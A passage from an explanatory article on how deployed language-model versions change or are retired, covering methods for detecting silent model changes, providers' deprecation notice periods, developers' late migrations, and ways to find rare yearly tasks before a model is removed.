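Chauvin and colleagues also report that the method can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Every method they tried had trouble detecting LoRA, a very common kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and uses fewer computing resources. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning did.

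They then used log-probability tracking on real services, sending hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. An ordinary 5% significance test, run every hour, would raise about 440 false alarms a year on each endpoint. They therefore compared each run of 24 readings with the next 24, and raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This strict rule could miss many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory.

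It still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Somebody who runs a task once a year on an average endpoint could therefore expect nearly one such change between runs. All but three of the suspected changes were on open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies serve. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change during a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, which is decent evidence that its older models stayed the same, at least in ways that affect the first token.

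Nobody outside the providers knows what the 37 changes were. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the early ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The biggest practical limit is that most services don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from more than 60 providers, only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that answered a test request returned them. A provider can also withdraw an option it used to offer. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to refuse requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does not support log probabilities.

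### Detecting a change from the text alone

Model equality testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin) needs only the text of the answers. The tester collects answers to the same prompts on two dates and measures how similar they are by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If answers from different dates resemble each other less than answers from the same date do, the model has probably changed. Chauvin and colleagues tried this on TinyChange with 25 prompts, ten answers to each and 50 tokens per answer. The method scored only 0.670, and it reliably detected a change only after they deleted half of a model's weights. More answers would make it more sensitive, but hourly monitoring at this scale already costs $146 a year.

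Text is a weak signal because it usually stays the same when the probabilities shift slightly. In a follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) address this with a method called B3IT, which uses prompts for which a small shift does change the text. They call these prompts border inputs because the model is on the border between two answers.

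The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. If two tokens have raw scores that differ by g, then at temperature T the odds in favor of the higher one are e^(g/T) to 1. Suppose T is 0.01 and two tokens are tied, so the model picks each half the time. An update that moves their scores apart by 0.02 raises the odds to e², or about 7.4 to 1, and the model then picks one of them 88% of the time. A couple of dozen requests would usually reveal that change. If one token had started out ahead by 2, its odds would have been e²⁰⁰ to 1, and the same update could lower them only to e¹⁹⁸ to 1. The model would give the same answer every time, before and after the update.

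Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. With only two candidate tokens, their formula for the strength of the signal relative to the noise becomes:

SNR² = p(1 − p) × d² / T²

Here p is the probability of one of the tokens, and d is how fast the gap between the two scores changes as the weights change. If the two tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so the signal grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the signal disappears.

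The tester finds border inputs by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature the service allows and keeping those that get more than one answer. If two tokens are equally likely, three tries will show both 75% of the time. Border inputs were easy to find in practice even though exact ties should be very rare, presumably because rounding differences between requests can tip a near tie either way. The search took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. The tester then samples each border input more times to record its usual mix of answers, and later checks whether that mix has changed.

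On TinyChange, B3IT was about as accurate as methods that use log probabilities, and it cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text. Chauvin and colleagues also tried it on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and easily found border inputs on most of them. Log-probability tracking had covered a much narrower range of providers.

| Method | What the service must offer | What the tester compares | Score on TinyChange | Cost |
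|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
| B3IT | A very low temperature | First tokens on border inputs | About as good as log-probability methods | 1/30 of the next best text-only method |
| Model equality testing | Text only | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 a year |

(The yearly costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.)

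For some of the newest models, only the least sensitive of these methods is available. OpenAI does not let customers set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, which rules out log-probability tracking and the normal form of B3IT. Model equality testing would still work. At the prices on OpenAI's page for the model, one full comparison would cost about $1.30, plus the charge for the model's reasoning, which customers can't switch off. The freight company could afford to run the test every month, but the test would detect only fairly large changes.

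### From an alarm to a broken task

An alarm from any of these methods means that the model's outputs have shifted, but it doesn't show which tasks the change affected or whether it broke any. The prompt "x", for example, is unrelated to customs files. Log-probability tracking can raise an alarm after a move to new chips, or after one step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation, which users would hardly notice. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them differed. Chauvin and colleagues attributed this to a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens.

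A behavior can break without setting off an alarm. A new safety filter for chemicals would not change the result for the letter "x", and neither would a fault in the customer's own harness. Monitoring from outside can also miss a fault that affects only some of a provider's servers. Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests. A monitor that sends one request an hour would encounter an error that common about once every five days, and one odd reading among 24 would barely move the average. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers could use log-probability tracking themselves. A provider could test each server separately, and a misconfigured one would probably stand out.

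For people with rare tasks, an alarm is mainly useful because it tells them when to run those tasks again. Suppose the freight company keeps last January's ledger and the file that the customs office accepted. If an alarm goes off in June, the company can convert the ledger again that week and compare the result with the accepted file. If the task has broken, it then has about seven months to fix the prompt or find another model. The company has to start monitoring while the task still works, because it can't collect the old version's answers later.

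### The case against pinning

Pinning can mean missing fixes. In September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus after users complained that its predecessor mixed Chinese and English and sometimes produced odd characters. A customer pinned to the earlier version would have kept those faults. Pinned customers also miss updates to the weights that are meant to make a model harder to trick into harmful answers.

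But customers who pin a version still get some fixes. OpenAI applied its image fixes for GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna under the existing model names, so customers got them without doing anything. They can also move to a newer version when it has a fix they need. For a rare task that already works, most fixes bring little benefit, and each new version could break it.

The other common objection is that pinning only postpones breakages. Every provider eventually retires old versions, and a customer who has skipped six updates then has to accept them all at once. If each update has a 5% chance of breaking a certain task, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the six breaks it is about 26%. The customer then has to work out which update broke the task, which they would already know if they had tested it after each one.

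This argument is good for daily tasks but much weaker for yearly ones, because an alias doesn't divide the jump into smaller steps unless somebody runs the task between updates. If the freight company used an alias and did nothing until January, it would face the same six updates and the same 26% risk, on a date that the providers had chosen. With a pinned version, the company can test each new release on last year's ledger while its real work stays on the old one. If a release fails, the company can compare the two versions side by side while the provider still serves both.

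## What happens when a pinned version is retired

Pinning works only while the provider still serves the version. After the retirement date, requests for that version usually fail, but sometimes they go to a different model. Customers have to test a replacement between the deprecation date, when the provider announces the retirement, and the retirement date. If a task runs once a year, both dates can pass before it runs again.

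### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and at least three months for image models and specialized variants such as its coding models. It may give only two weeks for previews, and it can retire any model faster for safety or compliance reasons. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would stop working three months later, on 14 January 2027, although they don't seem to belong to any category with a shorter notice period. ChatGPT users can get much less notice. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

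According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It seldom gives much more. It deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026 and will retire it exactly 60 days later. Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, which is one year after release. For example, it released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and will not retire it before 16 April 2027. This guarantee is slightly too short for a yearly task, which can run twice within it only if the first run falls on release day. In practice models last a little longer. Anthropic served the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot of 29 September 2025 for 14 months, which leaves room for two yearly runs if the first comes within two months of release.

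Google publishes an "earliest" shutdown date for its generally available Gemini models and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews, according to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how developers respond to retirements. But a Gemini model name may keep working after Google retires the model behind it. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and routed its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older model had been generally available for only eight weeks, based on the release date in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026).

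Google's next notice affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older and more established model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that on 2 November Google announced it would send requests for this model to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. Google warned customers about breaking changes, such as the removal of sampling parameters (settings like temperature). A program that used none of the affected features would simply start getting answers from another model.

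Customers who reach a model through a cloud host may have a different deadline. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, and Google Cloud does the same for the Claude models it manages. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* refers customers to the terms of service to find the minimum notice for Google's own cloud models. DigitalOcean emails customers before a retirement and returns a 404 error afterwards, but it may adjust its notice periods to fit the schedules of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

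Some hosts switch customers to a new model before the old one's retirement date. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft planned to retire standard GPT-4o deployments on 31 March 2026 but start upgrading them automatically on 9 March. A customer who planned to finish testing at the end of the month could have lost the old version three weeks early.

Make, a service for building automated workflows, has handled retirements in two ways. When OpenAI retired several GPT-4 previews in March 2026, Make redirected requests for those models to GPT-4.1. According to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, existing workflows might still show the old model's name in the menu. For two chat models that OpenAI retired in August, Make instead told customers in its *OpenAI* notice that workflows using them would stop running.

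### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first GPT-4o snapshot, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and several other models on 23 October. Kim calls this the largest deprecation notice to date. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counts eleven base models and six entries for fine-tuned ones.

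The shutdown went ahead on schedule, as Batista (2026) reported four days later in *Fim de uma era*. Batista doesn't say how many applications broke, and Kim's data end in September, so the size of the damage is unknown.

Customers had six months to prepare, but the list of models kept changing. OpenAI's email had also named an embedding model that OpenAI did not intend to retire, according to the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026). The email listed "gpt-4-turbo" without its dated snapshot, and gave an October date for a GPT-4 preview that OpenAI had already shut down in March. An August copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the March 2025 snapshot of "gpt-4o-mini-tts", a speech model, as shut down on 23 July, but in November OpenAI listed it as available until 6 January 2027. Forum users had wanted to keep it because, they said, the newer snapshot didn't follow instructions properly.

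It was even harder to tell what would happen to fine-tuned models. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that fine-tuned versions of certain base models would remain available after those base models were retired. In October 2026, Digital Matters found that sentence still on the deprecations page under the old entries, while the new entries listed fine-tuned models for shutdown. By November, OpenAI had added a plain statement that fine-tuned versions follow their base models' retirement schedule.

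### How late developers migrate

Kim measured how developers respond to retirements by searching GitHub for commits (saved code changes). The search used 22 phrases that combined the names of retired models or services with words such as "migrate" and "deprecated". It found 22,555 commits from 2024 to September 2026, in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of these commits to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 3,933 of those, the shutdown date had already passed.

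Two people independently checked a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed closely on five of the six things they recorded, including whether a commit was really a migration. Only 62% of the commits were genuine migrations. The others updated a list of models, switched to the model that was later retired, or just mentioned its name. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after them. Kim's correction for this raised the share of migrations made after the shutdown date from 72% to 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

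The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the migrations made after the shutdown, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

A late commit doesn't always mean an application was broken. Of the genuine late migrations in the sample, the two coders classed 40% as repairs to a live product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up model lists. Some developers may have stopped using the model in time and cleaned up their code later. If the 40% holds for the whole data set, roughly a third of all genuine migrations were late repairs.

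The share of late migrations varied with the length of the notice:

| Notice | What the provider retired | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 60–76 days | Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 | 79–97% |
| 114 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% |
| 179–183 days | DALL·E 2 and 3, o1-mini, previews of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 with vision | 59–97% |
| 234 days | GPT-4o realtime preview | 71% |
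| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 14% |

Longer notice probably helps developers migrate on time, but most were late even with six months. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by more than 60%. If 90% of migrations would otherwise be late, doubling the notice would lower that to about 77%. This estimate depends heavily on the Assistants API, an endpoint (a way of calling models) rather than a model. Developers had to rewrite code to replace it, which may have made them plan ahead. Without it, the average late share is 89% for the six retirements with the shortest notice and 77% for the five with about six to eight months. Across the 13 retirements for which Kim could calculate it, the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53 (p = 0.06). All the shortest notices also came from Anthropic, so other differences between the companies could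 explain part of the pattern.

Experience didn't seem to help projects migrate on time. In 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although the later fixes came sooner after the shutdown. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones. Among projects that already sent their requests through software that can switch between models, 70% of migrations were late.

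Most failures were obvious, because requests returned errors and a feature stopped working. But in 14 of the 180 genuine migrations the coders examined (8%), the application had hidden the error. Some programs replaced it with an apology in the chat window, an empty result or demo data. An app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, so a test with a golden retriever would not have revealed the failure.

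Even a correct repair can introduce a regression if nobody checks the new model's answers. In 94% of migrations, developers had written the model's name directly into the source code. Repairs were typically small, adding a median of six lines in applications that relied only on prompts. Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, although 11% of the commits added a line that tested or checked something. Developers can test a model without mentioning it in a commit message, so the share who tested is probably higher, but many seem to have changed the name without testing the new model.

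Kim could see only public projects whose developers named the old model in a commit message. Private companies with paying customers may respond faster. Projects that never migrated are missing from the data, and programs for yearly tasks are especially likely to be among them.

### When the notice falls between two runs

Suppose that a task runs once every T days, and that the provider gives N days' notice on a date unrelated to the task. The chance that a run falls within the notice period is:

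P = N / T, or 1 if N is greater than T

A task that runs once a year has a 16% chance (60/365) of running during a 60-day notice period. The other 84% of the time, its next run comes after the shutdown.

| How often the task runs | Two weeks' notice | 60 days' notice | Six months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Quarterly | 15% | 66% | 100% |
| Yearly | 4% | 16% | 50% |

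Even when a run falls within a 60-day notice period, the user has on average only 30 days left to test a replacement. The old version works normally during that run, so the user has no reason to look for a retirement notice.

Many real yearly tasks fall in January rather than on random dates, so the time of year can matter more than the length of the notice. Suppose the freight company had pinned GPT-5's August 2025 snapshot for its customs file in January 2026. OpenAI announced the retirement on 11 June and set the shutdown for 11 December, so all six months of notice fell between two January runs. With Claude Opus 4.5, the company would have had only 60 days' notice, from 23 November to 22 January, but a run in the first three weeks of January would still have worked, and the company could have tried a replacement on the same ledger that day.

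An email could solve this problem, but it may not reach a customer who rarely uses the model. OpenAI emails customers "actively using" the model, and Anthropic emails those with "active deployments" on its own API. Neither company defines "active" in its policy, so a customer whose last request was in January may not count as active in June. Anthropic advises cloud customers to look up their own retirement dates instead of relying on an email.

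Even a team about to launch a product can overlook a model's upcoming retirement. In *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, Marián describes returning to a project after a break, ready to deploy it on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and finding that the model would be retired in two months.

An email from the provider can also be wrong. In *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, priyata reports getting a 404 error for a model that OpenAI had promised by email to keep until January 2027.

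### Finding rare users before a removal

Software companies have long had to find out who still uses an old feature before they remove it. They can count its users, put warnings in its responses, or switch it off briefly to see who complains. All three methods can miss people who use the feature once a year.

A daily usage count almost entirely misses people who need a model only once a year. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* reported that when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. If another 365,000 people each needed GPT-4o on one day a year, they would add only about 1,000 people to the count on an average day, or 0.001% of daily users.

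OpenAI's fine-tuning rules can also exclude organizations that rarely use their models. Since 2 July 2026, OpenAI has let organizations create fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform only if they have run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. An organization that runs its fine-tuned model only in January doesn't qualify in July, so if OpenAI retires the base model then, the organization can't use the platform to train a replacement. Active customers will no longer be able to create fine-tuning jobs there from 6 January 2027.

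Providers could avoid this by counting use over the past 13 months, which allows for a yearly task that runs a few weeks late. They would need to keep only the account, model name and date of each request, not the customer's text. They could then email every account that had used the retiring model in that time.

Some developers in the study learned of a retirement only from a 404 error, and Kim points out that an email to the account that created the API key may go to a contractor. Kim suggests adding a warning header, a line of information sent with each reply but not part of the answer, so that the warning would reach the program that depends on the model.

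Warnings have two problems. Developers often ignore them, and Kim cites research in which Java programmers never updated most of their calls to deprecated functions. A yearly task would also get a warning only if it ran during the notice period, so the 16% figure applies again. Providers that set a minimum lifetime could solve the second problem by including the earliest retirement date in every reply from the day a model is released. The freight company's January log would then show whether the model was certain to last until the next run.

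A brownout is a short planned outage. The provider refuses requests for the old version for, say, an hour, then restores it. Programs that still depend on it fail during that hour, and their owners have time to fix them before the permanent shutdown. GitHub used brownouts in 2021 before it stopped accepting account passwords for uploading and downloading code with Git.

Brownouts are good at exposing forgotten programs that run all the time, but much worse at exposing yearly tasks. If a provider switched off a model for one full day in each month of a six-month notice period, a task that runs on one random day a year would have a 1.6% chance of running into an outage. Even then, the application might hide the error. To catch yearly tasks, a provider needs a record of past use or a notice period of at least a year.

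### A checklist for developers

Until providers do this, developers have to track retirements themselves. For a task that seldom runs, most of the work is best done right after a successful run, while the old version is available and somebody still remembers how the task works.

1. Find every place that names the model, including configuration files, cloud deployments and the menus of third-party tools. Keep the name in one setting if possible. In 26% of the migrations in Kim's study, developers had to change it in three or more files. For Claude, Anthropic lets customers export their usage by API key and model, which can turn up forgotten programs if the export goes back a full year.
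2. Look up the retirement date on the platform that actually serves the model. Compare it with the date of the next run, and leave enough time to test a replacement. A model that retires in ten months may seem safe today, but it will be gone before next year's run.
3. Automate the check and run it every week. OpenAI's API returns a shutdown date for some models, and endoflife.date tracks the support status of OpenAI's models in one place. Kim recommends a check that runs with a project's other automated tests, but many projects run those only when somebody changes the code, which may never happen in a program for a yearly task.
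4. Send retirement notices to a shared mailbox that people still read after a colleague leaves.
5. Save the inputs and accepted outputs of the last good run, along with the prompt and settings. Run the old version several more times on the same inputs while it is still available, because one output doesn't show how much its answers vary.
6. Test the replacement on those inputs with the real prompt, settings and tools. Check which replacement the provider currently recommends, because the advice can change during the notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the successor to GPT-5, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol.
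7. Make the program stop with a clear error if the model is unavailable. If the service returns the name of the model that answered, record it and compare it with the one requested.
8. Start earlier if the task uses a fine-tuned model, and keep the training data. In Kim's study, migrations of fine-tuned applications added a median of 693 lines of code.

Some organizations offer an alias to spare their users most of this work. Duke OIT's *Action Required* (2026) passed on OpenAI's retirement notices for Duke University's AI service and suggested switching to the model name "duke-current" for future compatibility. That should keep applications running after a retirement, but somebody still has to test the rare tasks each time the model behind the name changes.

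### What keeping the old weights does for users

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term. It says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Keeping the weights might let researchers study the old models again one day. It could also help Anthropic investigate complaints, since engineers could run a customer's request on the old version to check whether the new one is worse.

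Preserving a retired model's weights doesn't keep a customer's program working. Requests for Claude Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's API have failed since 5 August 2026, and Anthropic has set no date for making its old models available again. Even if they return, an old program might not run unchanged. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting for every model, so a program that sets a temperature would also need an older version of the API. The safety filters and the software that runs the model may have changed as well.

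OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time, according to OpenAI (2026). People with a yearly task are unlikely to complain together like that. For the API, OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown date, but a company with one job a year would probably find the price hard to justify.

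Customers who need the same model for years can download an open-weight one and run it themselves, so no provider can retire it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) studied 323 open-source projects that use such models. The projects changed their models between consecutive releases in 406 of 2,814 cases (14%), about a third as often as they changed their software libraries. They also tended to add new models without removing old ones. The freight company could keep an open-weight model just for its customs file, if the model does the task well enough. It would also have to keep a computer that can run the model and test any updates to the software around it.

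## Listing the rare tasks that users depend on

Saving last year's inputs and testing a replacement model on them only works if somebody remembers that the task exists. The freight company knows about its customs file, but a larger organization may have hundreds of such tasks in teams that never talk to each other, and its software and model suppliers know even less about them. Somebody therefore has to list these tasks before anyone can test them.

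The list needs one row per task. Each row should record who depends on the task, when it last ran and when it will run next, which model and prompt it uses, where to find the last accepted output, and what people would do without it.

### Where to look

The logs are the best place to start, if they go back at least a full year. Programs tend to send the same prompt repeatedly with different data in it. A developer can strip the names, numbers and dates out of every request, group the requests whose remaining text matches, and count the runs, customers and months in each group. This covers all the automated traffic, whereas a sample could miss rare tasks. Groups that appear in only one or two months of the year deserve attention first. The method works badly for chats, because users word the same request differently.

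Tasks that haven't run yet don't appear in logs, but a team can find them in the code that calls the model. They can search it for model names and API calls, then read the conditions around each call. For example, a program may use the model only if a file is unusually large or the customer is in Andorra. The team can also check schedulers for jobs that rarely run. In cron, the standard scheduler on Unix systems, a job marked "0 6 2 1 *" runs only at 6 a.m. on 2 January each year.

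Saved instructions are another good source of rare tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that 26.6% of Codex users use skills, which let people share instructions for complex workflows. Someone thought each workflow was worth writing down, so a skill that nobody has opened for months may well cover a yearly task.

Support tickets show which tasks people cared about enough to report when they failed. They overrepresent customers who complain, but a three-year-old ticket about minus signs in a customs file would be very valuable. Contracts can contain promises that nobody has needed yet, such as support for a certain language or a report within ten days of an audit. A team can find tasks tied to the calendar by checking the dates for taxes, customs, license renewals and statistical returns in every country where customers operate, and asking who prepares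 each filing and how.

Interviews take the most time, but they can uncover tasks that left no trace in any system the developer controls. Going through the past year month by month with a user's calendar open, and asking what they would have to do by hand if the model disappeared, works better than asking what they use the model for, because people mostly answer that question by describing last week. The people who receive the outputs are also worth interviewing, since they may know about a deadline or format rule that the sender has forgotten.

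### Why a random sample misses rare tasks

For chats and other free-form requests, somebody has to read a sample, or have a model read one. Suppose a task makes up one in 10,000 requests and the sample contains 5,000 random requests. The chance that none of them belongs to the task is:

0.9999^5,000 = 0.61

So there is a 61% chance that the sample contains no examples of the task. Sampling about 30,000 requests gives a 95% chance of including at least one. But a single example is easy to dismiss, and a 95% chance of including at least five requires about 92,000 requests.

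Even when a random sample includes a rare category, it may contain too few examples to be useful. Xu and Wu drew 500 questions at random from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. The sample had 180 science questions and 135 engineering questions, but only six on law, four on military science and one on sociology. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the military science score fell from 54.5% to 27.0%, which is equivalent to getting about one more of the four questions wrong. They asked each question 50 times, which shows that the model got worse on those four questions but reveals little about the rest of the subject. A random sample suited their purpose of studying the whole test. To learn about each of the 13 fields, they could have drawn about 38 questions from each without increasing the total.

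Stratified sampling splits the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws requests from each one separately. If a task makes up a share p of a stratum and the tester draws n requests from it, the chance of missing the task there is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying these chances across all the strata gives the chance of missing the task altogether.

Suppose an accounting-software company has 400 customers and receives two million requests a year. One customer, an insurer, uses the model each January to convert 200 claims files into its regulator's format. Those files make up one request in 10,000, so a random sample of 5,000 requests has a 39% chance of including one. If the company instead drew one random request per customer per month, it would read 4,800 requests a year. If the insurer sent 250 requests in January, the one drawn that month would have an 80% chance of being a claims file, so the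 company would be about twice as likely to find the task while reading slightly fewer requests.

The choice of strata matters. If 200 different customers each ran a task once, the same scheme would find it only about 38% of the time, no better than a random sample. But if every run involved an unusual file type that appears in only 1,000 requests a year, drawing 20 of those requests would find the task 99% of the time. It therefore makes sense to draw several smaller samples, one each by customer, month, language and file type. These samples will overrepresent requests from small strata, so anyone estimating overall frequencies has to weight those requests down.

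Stratifying by month is especially important when a service is growing. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If requests grew steadily at the same rate, January accounted for about 8% of the half-year's traffic and June for 29%. A random sample from the whole period would contain very few examples of tasks that people do only in January.

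### Estimating what is still missing

Once the sample is sorted into kinds of task, a simple formula estimates how much of the traffic belongs to kinds that haven't turned up yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking work:

share of traffic in unseen kinds ≈ N₁ / N

The number of sampled requests that are the only one of their kind, divided by the total number sampled, estimates the share of traffic that belongs to kinds the sample missed. If 600 of 50,000 sampled requests are the only one of their kind, that share is about 1.2%.

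This works because a request removed at random from the sample stands in for the next request to arrive. The removed request's kind is missing from the rest of the sample only if it appeared exactly once, which is true of 600 of the 50,000 requests. The next request should therefore also be of a new kind about 1.2% of the time.

For the accounting-software company, 1.2% is 24,000 requests a year. The formula doesn't measure how many different tasks these requests include or whether any of those tasks matter. There could be 1,200 kinds of task with 20 requests each, or 24,000 requests that nobody will ever repeat.

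The estimate also depends on how finely the sorter divides the tasks. If "convert a ledger to another format" counts as one kind, the freight company's customs file is no longer counted separately, N₁ falls, and the list looks nearly complete. Treating every file format as its own kind raises N₁. Two requests should count as the same kind only if one test could reasonably cover both. If the sample consists of whole sessions, retries can also distort the estimate, because a user who sends the same strange request five times makes it look like an established task. Counting each customer only once per kind fixes this.

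The formula is least accurate for seasonal tasks because it assumes that future requests will come from the same mix as the sample. A June sample can give a good estimate of what is missing from June's traffic, but however large it is, it contains no information about January's. Even a full year of logs can miss requests about a permit that is renewed every five years.

More sophisticated forecasts of rare events have the same weakness. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to use test sets of hundreds or thousands of requests to predict harmful answers that might appear among the billions of requests models handle each day. They measured how likely each test request was to produce the harmful answer, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. In one set of forecasts, they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000,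 and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. But somebody has to specify the behavior in advance, and the test requests have to come from the same mix as the real ones. Jones and colleagues point out that even data from a beta test doesn't account for changes over time.

For seasonal tasks, comparing two separate lists is more useful. Suppose interviews turn up 40 yearly tasks, a search of the code turns up 60, and 24 are on both lists. The interviews then found 24 of the 60 tasks in the code, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all yearly tasks, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 76, so about 24 are still missing. This calculation, which biologists also use to count fish, assumes that being on one list doesn't make a task more or less likely to be on the other. In practice, well-known tasks tend to be on both, so the real number missing is probably higher.

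### How providers study use without reading conversations

A model's provider has far more traffic than any of its customers, but has good reasons not to let staff read it. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, one system for studying conversations without having staff read them. Claude summarizes each conversation in a sample, leaving out personal details. Another program groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters, and Claude names the clusters and arranges them under broader headings. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

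Clio can find uses that nobody thought to look for. It found a lot of programming, but also crossword hints, dream interpretation and disaster preparedness. Anthropic's later Economic Index reports used Clio to match conversations to a US government list of job tasks, and eventually also covered businesses that use the API.

OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, used models to sort messages from about a million conversations into a fixed set of two dozen topics, without any researcher reading the messages. It covered only consumer accounts. Johnston and colleagues later used an automated pipeline to study Codex use on personal accounts, organizational accounts and the accounts of OpenAI's own staff.

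Such studies are good at showing broad changes. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advice made up 9.0% of Americans' work requests to ChatGPT, up from 5.5% a year earlier. But even the 165 job tasks it mentions would average 0.6% of work requests each, about 60 times the share of a task that makes up one request in 10,000.

Minimum cluster sizes hide rare tasks by design. With a hypothetical minimum of 500 conversations per cluster, a task would have to make up at least 0.05% of a million-conversation sample to appear as its own cluster. The freight company's file would be discarded or end up in a large cluster about converting spreadsheets. The provider can't simply lower the minimum, which exists because a cluster containing one company's customs filings could identify the company.

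A provider that looks for rare tasks only in stored conversations will miss some of the most important ones. Businesses with confidential data can often get a contract under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or outputs. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reason to want one. They also handle many unusual forms and legal deadlines, and are among the customers that a broken behavior could harm most.

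Providers could partly solve this by running the clustering separately for each business customer, with the customer's permission, and showing the results only to that customer. That would remove the need for a minimum size. They could also ask customers directly which tasks must keep working.

### What OpenAI meant by "long-tail usage"

Thibault Sottiaux's remark about missing high "long-tail usage", which Xu and Wu cite, was about quotas, though out of context it could easily be read as an admission that OpenAI had overlooked rare tasks. The post they cite, from 29 July 2026, is titled "Sol community update: GPT-5.6 Sol usage quotas". Codex subscribers were complaining that their allowances ran out too fast. In the OpenAI forum thread *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, one user describes a fix of about 40 lines that consumed around 15% of a five-hour limit,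 and recalls Sottiaux, who goes by Tibo, explaining that the limits hadn't changed but that Sol used more tools. "Usage" therefore meant how much of their allowance people consumed, and the long tail was the people or sessions that consumed far more than most.

Xu and Wu's data show a similar pattern. On their instruction-following test, the median number of tokens per request rose by 13% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, from 992 to 1,118. The 95th percentile, which one request in 20 exceeds, rose by 68%, from 3,339 to 5,613. A team that looked only at medians would have missed most of this increase. Both figures fell on SuperGPQA, so testing only knowledge questions would not have revealed the increase at all.

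Some of the heavy consumption did come from unusual kinds of work. Sina's *因用量消耗过快，OpenAI Codex将重置额度* (2026) reports that by 24 August, Sottiaux's team had found three problems that affected usage. One was an inefficiency in long sessions that contained images and were compacted several times. In another forum thread, *Sudden extreme reduction in remaining usage even with Pro 5x*, a user counted 38 compactions in a single response. The user had asked for the equivalent of 20 to 30 lines of code and saw their remaining weekly allowance fall from about 43% to 26%.

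Looking at the heaviest users can therefore uncover some odd workflows, but it will miss the freight company, which runs one job a year and would be among the service's lightest users.

### Ranking the tasks by reliance

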